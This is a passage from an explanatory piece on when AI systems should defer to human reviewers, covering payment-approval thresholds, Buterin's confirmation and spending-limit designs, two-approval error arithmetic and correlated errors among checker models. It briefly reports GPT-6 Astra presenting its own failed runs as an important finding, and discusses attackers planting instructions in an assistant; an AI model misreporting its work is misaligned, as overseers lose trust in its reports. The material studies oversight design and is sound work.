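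Their main result is that, to make as few errors as possible, the system should defer when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case. The model's confidence alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to defer. If a scan is so blurred that the assistant has a 55 percent chance of reading a digit correctly and a clerk looking at the same scan has a 50 percent chance, deferring to the clerk makes an error more likely. The clerk can help by phoning the supplier for new information. Conversely, even if the assistant is 95 percent sure that a delivery arrived intact, the system should defer to the warehouse worker who unpacked it, because the worker is more likely to be right.

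This rule leaves out the cost of a second opinion. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) gives a version that includes it, in which a system should defer if the expected reduction in errors exceeds that cost. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) extends the rule to several experts. Each case goes to the expert most likely to be right, unless the model is at least as likely to be right. At the firm, a question about tax would go to the accountant and a question about damaged goods to the warehouse.

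Mozannar and Sontag also show that it can be a mistake to train a model first and decide afterwards when it should defer. A model that is too simple to do well on every kind of case should concentrate on those where the person does badly, even if this makes it worse on the others. They designed a training method that takes this into account. A firm that rents a language model usually can't retrain it, but it can still use the rule for deferral.

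The table shows how a firm might apply these ideas to its invoices, using the break-even amount from the first example.

| Invoice | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,670 euros, and matches the order and the stored account | The model prepares the payment and fixed rules release it | A review costs more than it saves |
| Over 1,670 euros, and matches the same records | The owner | A review saves more than it costs |
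| Invoice number already paid | A rule refuses it | The records settle the case |
| Account number differs from the stored one | The owner, after phoning the supplier | The risk is high, and the invoice can't settle which number is right |
| Goods may be damaged | The warehouse worker | Only someone who has seen the goods knows |

People can review only so many cases a day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models deferred cases as a queue, in which each new case makes later ones wait longer. The downside of asking a person therefore grows with the queue, so the system should ask only about cases where the model is less reliable. In tests with Qwen models on medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when reviewers could keep up, but it improved results when they couldn't. For example, if twelve payments have to go out before the bank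 closes in five minutes, the owner should review the few with the highest expected loss.

### Buterin's designs for wallets and messages

Vitalik Buterin has proposed different levels of approval for different actions. He discussed how to handle large cryptocurrency payments in an early 2026 post on the social network Farcaster, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Human-Verified AI Wallets for Crypto Transactions*. U.Today's *Vitalik Buterin Issues Pros and Cons of AI Integration in Ethereum Wallets* (2026) quotes him as saying that he would not trust a language model with transactions or funds worth millions. Under his proposal, the AI would suggest a plan, a "light client" (a small program on the user's device that checks the network's data) would simulate it, and the user would then confirm it by hand.

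*My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026) suggests letting an assistant spend up to $100 a day without confirmation. With the error and catch rates used above, reviewing a $100 payment saves about 30 cents, so the cost rule also favors skipping the review. The limit also helps when nobody can estimate the probability of an error, as with planted instructions. An attacker who takes control of the assistant can spend only $100 a day, though this adds up to $3,000 if nobody notices for a month. Buterin would also limit the number of transactions and the data attached to them, because an attacker could use that data to send out private information.

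Buterin built a similar arrangement for his own messages. His assistant can read his email and Signal messages and can write to him, but he has to confirm any message to someone else. When he tested it by asking for a scam email, the model refused the first time and warned him the second time. He still wants the confirmation step because later attacks could be more sophisticated. The step also protects against leaks, since the assistant could reveal the private messages it has read.

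Buterin wants risky actions to require approval from both the person and the model. The person could overrule the model's refusal, but only with extra effort or after a delay. People get distracted and don't study databases of known scams, while models make other mistakes and attackers can tailor messages to fool them. He hopes the two fail in different ways, so that one catches what the other misses.

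A user could also state an instruction in several overlapping ways, with the system acting only if they match, as Buterin suggests according to ForkLog. For example, the owner might tell the assistant to pay the supplier's June invoice and separately enter 18,400 euros. If the assistant prepared a payment of 184,000 euros, the software would stop it.

### The arithmetic of two approvals

Suppose the model approves 2 percent of bad actions and the person approves 10 percent. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2 percent, of bad actions. But a bad action that the model misses may also be harder for the person to catch. If the person approves 60 percent of the bad actions that the model has approved, both approve 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2 percent, which is six times as many.

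A person who approves 10 percent of bad actions overall can approve 60 percent of those the model missed and only about 9 percent of those it caught. A firm that tests the model and the person separately won't see this difference. It has to test both on the same bad actions and count how many get past both.

Requiring two approvals also blocks more good actions. If the model wrongly refuses 3 percent of good actions, the person wrongly refuses 5 percent, and these errors are independent, the two checks together refuse 7.9 percent (1 − 0.97 × 0.95).

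| | Bad actions approved | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 3% |
| Person alone | 10% | 5% |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Both, when the person approves 60% of the model's misses | 1.2% | 5% to 8% |

A good check by a model reduces the value of a second check by a person. If 0.5 percent of payments are wrong and the model misses 2 percent of those, about one in 10,000 payments that reach the owner is wrong. If the owner's errors are independent of the model's, a 5-euro review is then worthwhile only for payments above about 54,000 euros. If the owner approves 60 percent of the wrong payments the model misses, that threshold rises to about 121,000 euros. The 18,400-euro invoice would no longer need the owner's approval, but only if the model's miss rate really is as low as 2 percent. By comparison, Anthropic's automated check missed 11 percent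 of dangerous commands.

The same Anthropic experiment gives some evidence about Buterin's hope. Its testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands overall. If their errors had been independent of the automated check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they refused six. Those commands therefore seem to have been harder for people to spot too. Testers' errors may overlap even more with a model's when they know the model has already approved an action, because automation bias then adds to the difficulty of the case.

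### A second model as checker

A second model is faster and cheaper than a person but more likely to share the first model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Among 349 models answering questions with up to ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

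Some of this agreement is unsurprising. Question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and two people who are both wrong would probably also agree more than a third of the time. A few of the official answers may also be wrong, in which case two capable models would both be marked wrong for giving the same right answer. But whatever the reason, a checker that would choose the same wrong answer will approve it.

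Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a checker from another company helped only a little. After allowing for other factors, models from the same company agreed on their errors two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies. The researchers also used models to grade one another. The graders overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. They also marked down more accurate models for correct answers to questions the graders would have got wrong.

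In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether language models could correct the errors of two decision models, including Jev, the model from the test with website requests. The models judged essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies against fixed criteria, and the researchers compared the results with human judgements. When Jev was wrong but most confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

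The obvious way to combine a decision model with a language model is to accept the decision model's confident verdicts and pass the uncertain ones to the language model. This improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the human judgements to choose the confidence threshold. More expensive language models didn't help more. The combination mainly saves money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much to run as the decision model. Some of the errors the models share may be differences of taste, since most of the models tended to give lower marks than the human raters did.

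Models can also misjudge their own results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A second model that read only the final report would have had little reason to doubt the finding.

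A second model is a better checker if it reads the firm's original order instead of rereading the invoice. But ordinary software can often compare the amounts on the order and the invoice, and it is unlikely to make the same errors as a model.

### When to ask people less often

As models improve, the cost rule requires fewer reviews. If the share of wrong payments falls from 0.5 to 0.05 percent, the break-even amount rises from about 1,670 to about 16,700 euros. Fewer review requests should also reduce approval fatigue.

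OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other leading model it tested. The comparison left out the automatic review and confirmation policy that OpenAI normally adds for users of Codex and ChatGPT Work. So OpenAI keeps some checks even on the model it considers its best aligned. A general test also can't measure how often the model will misread invoices from a particular firm's suppliers.

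Epoch AI reduced its oversight based on results from its own work. When it tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, the best models met 65 percent of the criteria. Hong and colleagues stress that work at this level still counts as failed, because a person has to find and fix the mistakes. But Claude Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. That success rate is good enough for a chart that someone will look at before publishing and can easily redo, but it would not be good enough for payments.

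A firm that wants to raise its limit for payments without review needs many more results than Epoch AI did. To raise the limit from 1,670 to 5,000 euros, with the same review cost and catch rate, it has to show that fewer than about one payment in 600 is wrong. It can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is that low if it checks 1,800 payments and finds no errors, because *n* checks without an error support a rate below about 3/*n*. To release the 18,400-euro invoice without review, it would need about 6,600 checks without an error. At 2,000 payments a year, that takes more than three years, and the firm will probably have replaced the model by then. Most firms will never have enough evidence of their own to stop checking their largest payments.

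These checks have to cover the kinds of payment that the firm wants to release, because a thousand correct payments to old suppliers don't show how the model handles payments to new ones. The firm should also test the model with fake invoices and planted instructions before raising a limit.

Once the firm stops reviewing a kind of payment, it stops learning how often the model gets those payments wrong. Saketos and colleagues point out that this can make a system permanently overestimate the model's accuracy. If the first few answers it checks happen to be right, it stops checking and never records the errors that would have changed its estimate. Their method avoids this by keeping the estimate deliberately low until it has enough results. A firm can get much the same protection by checking a random sample of the payments it releases. Checking 100 out of 2,000 costs 500 euros a year and would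 probably reveal a jump in the error rate to 5 percent, for example after the developer updates the model, but it would usually miss a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent.
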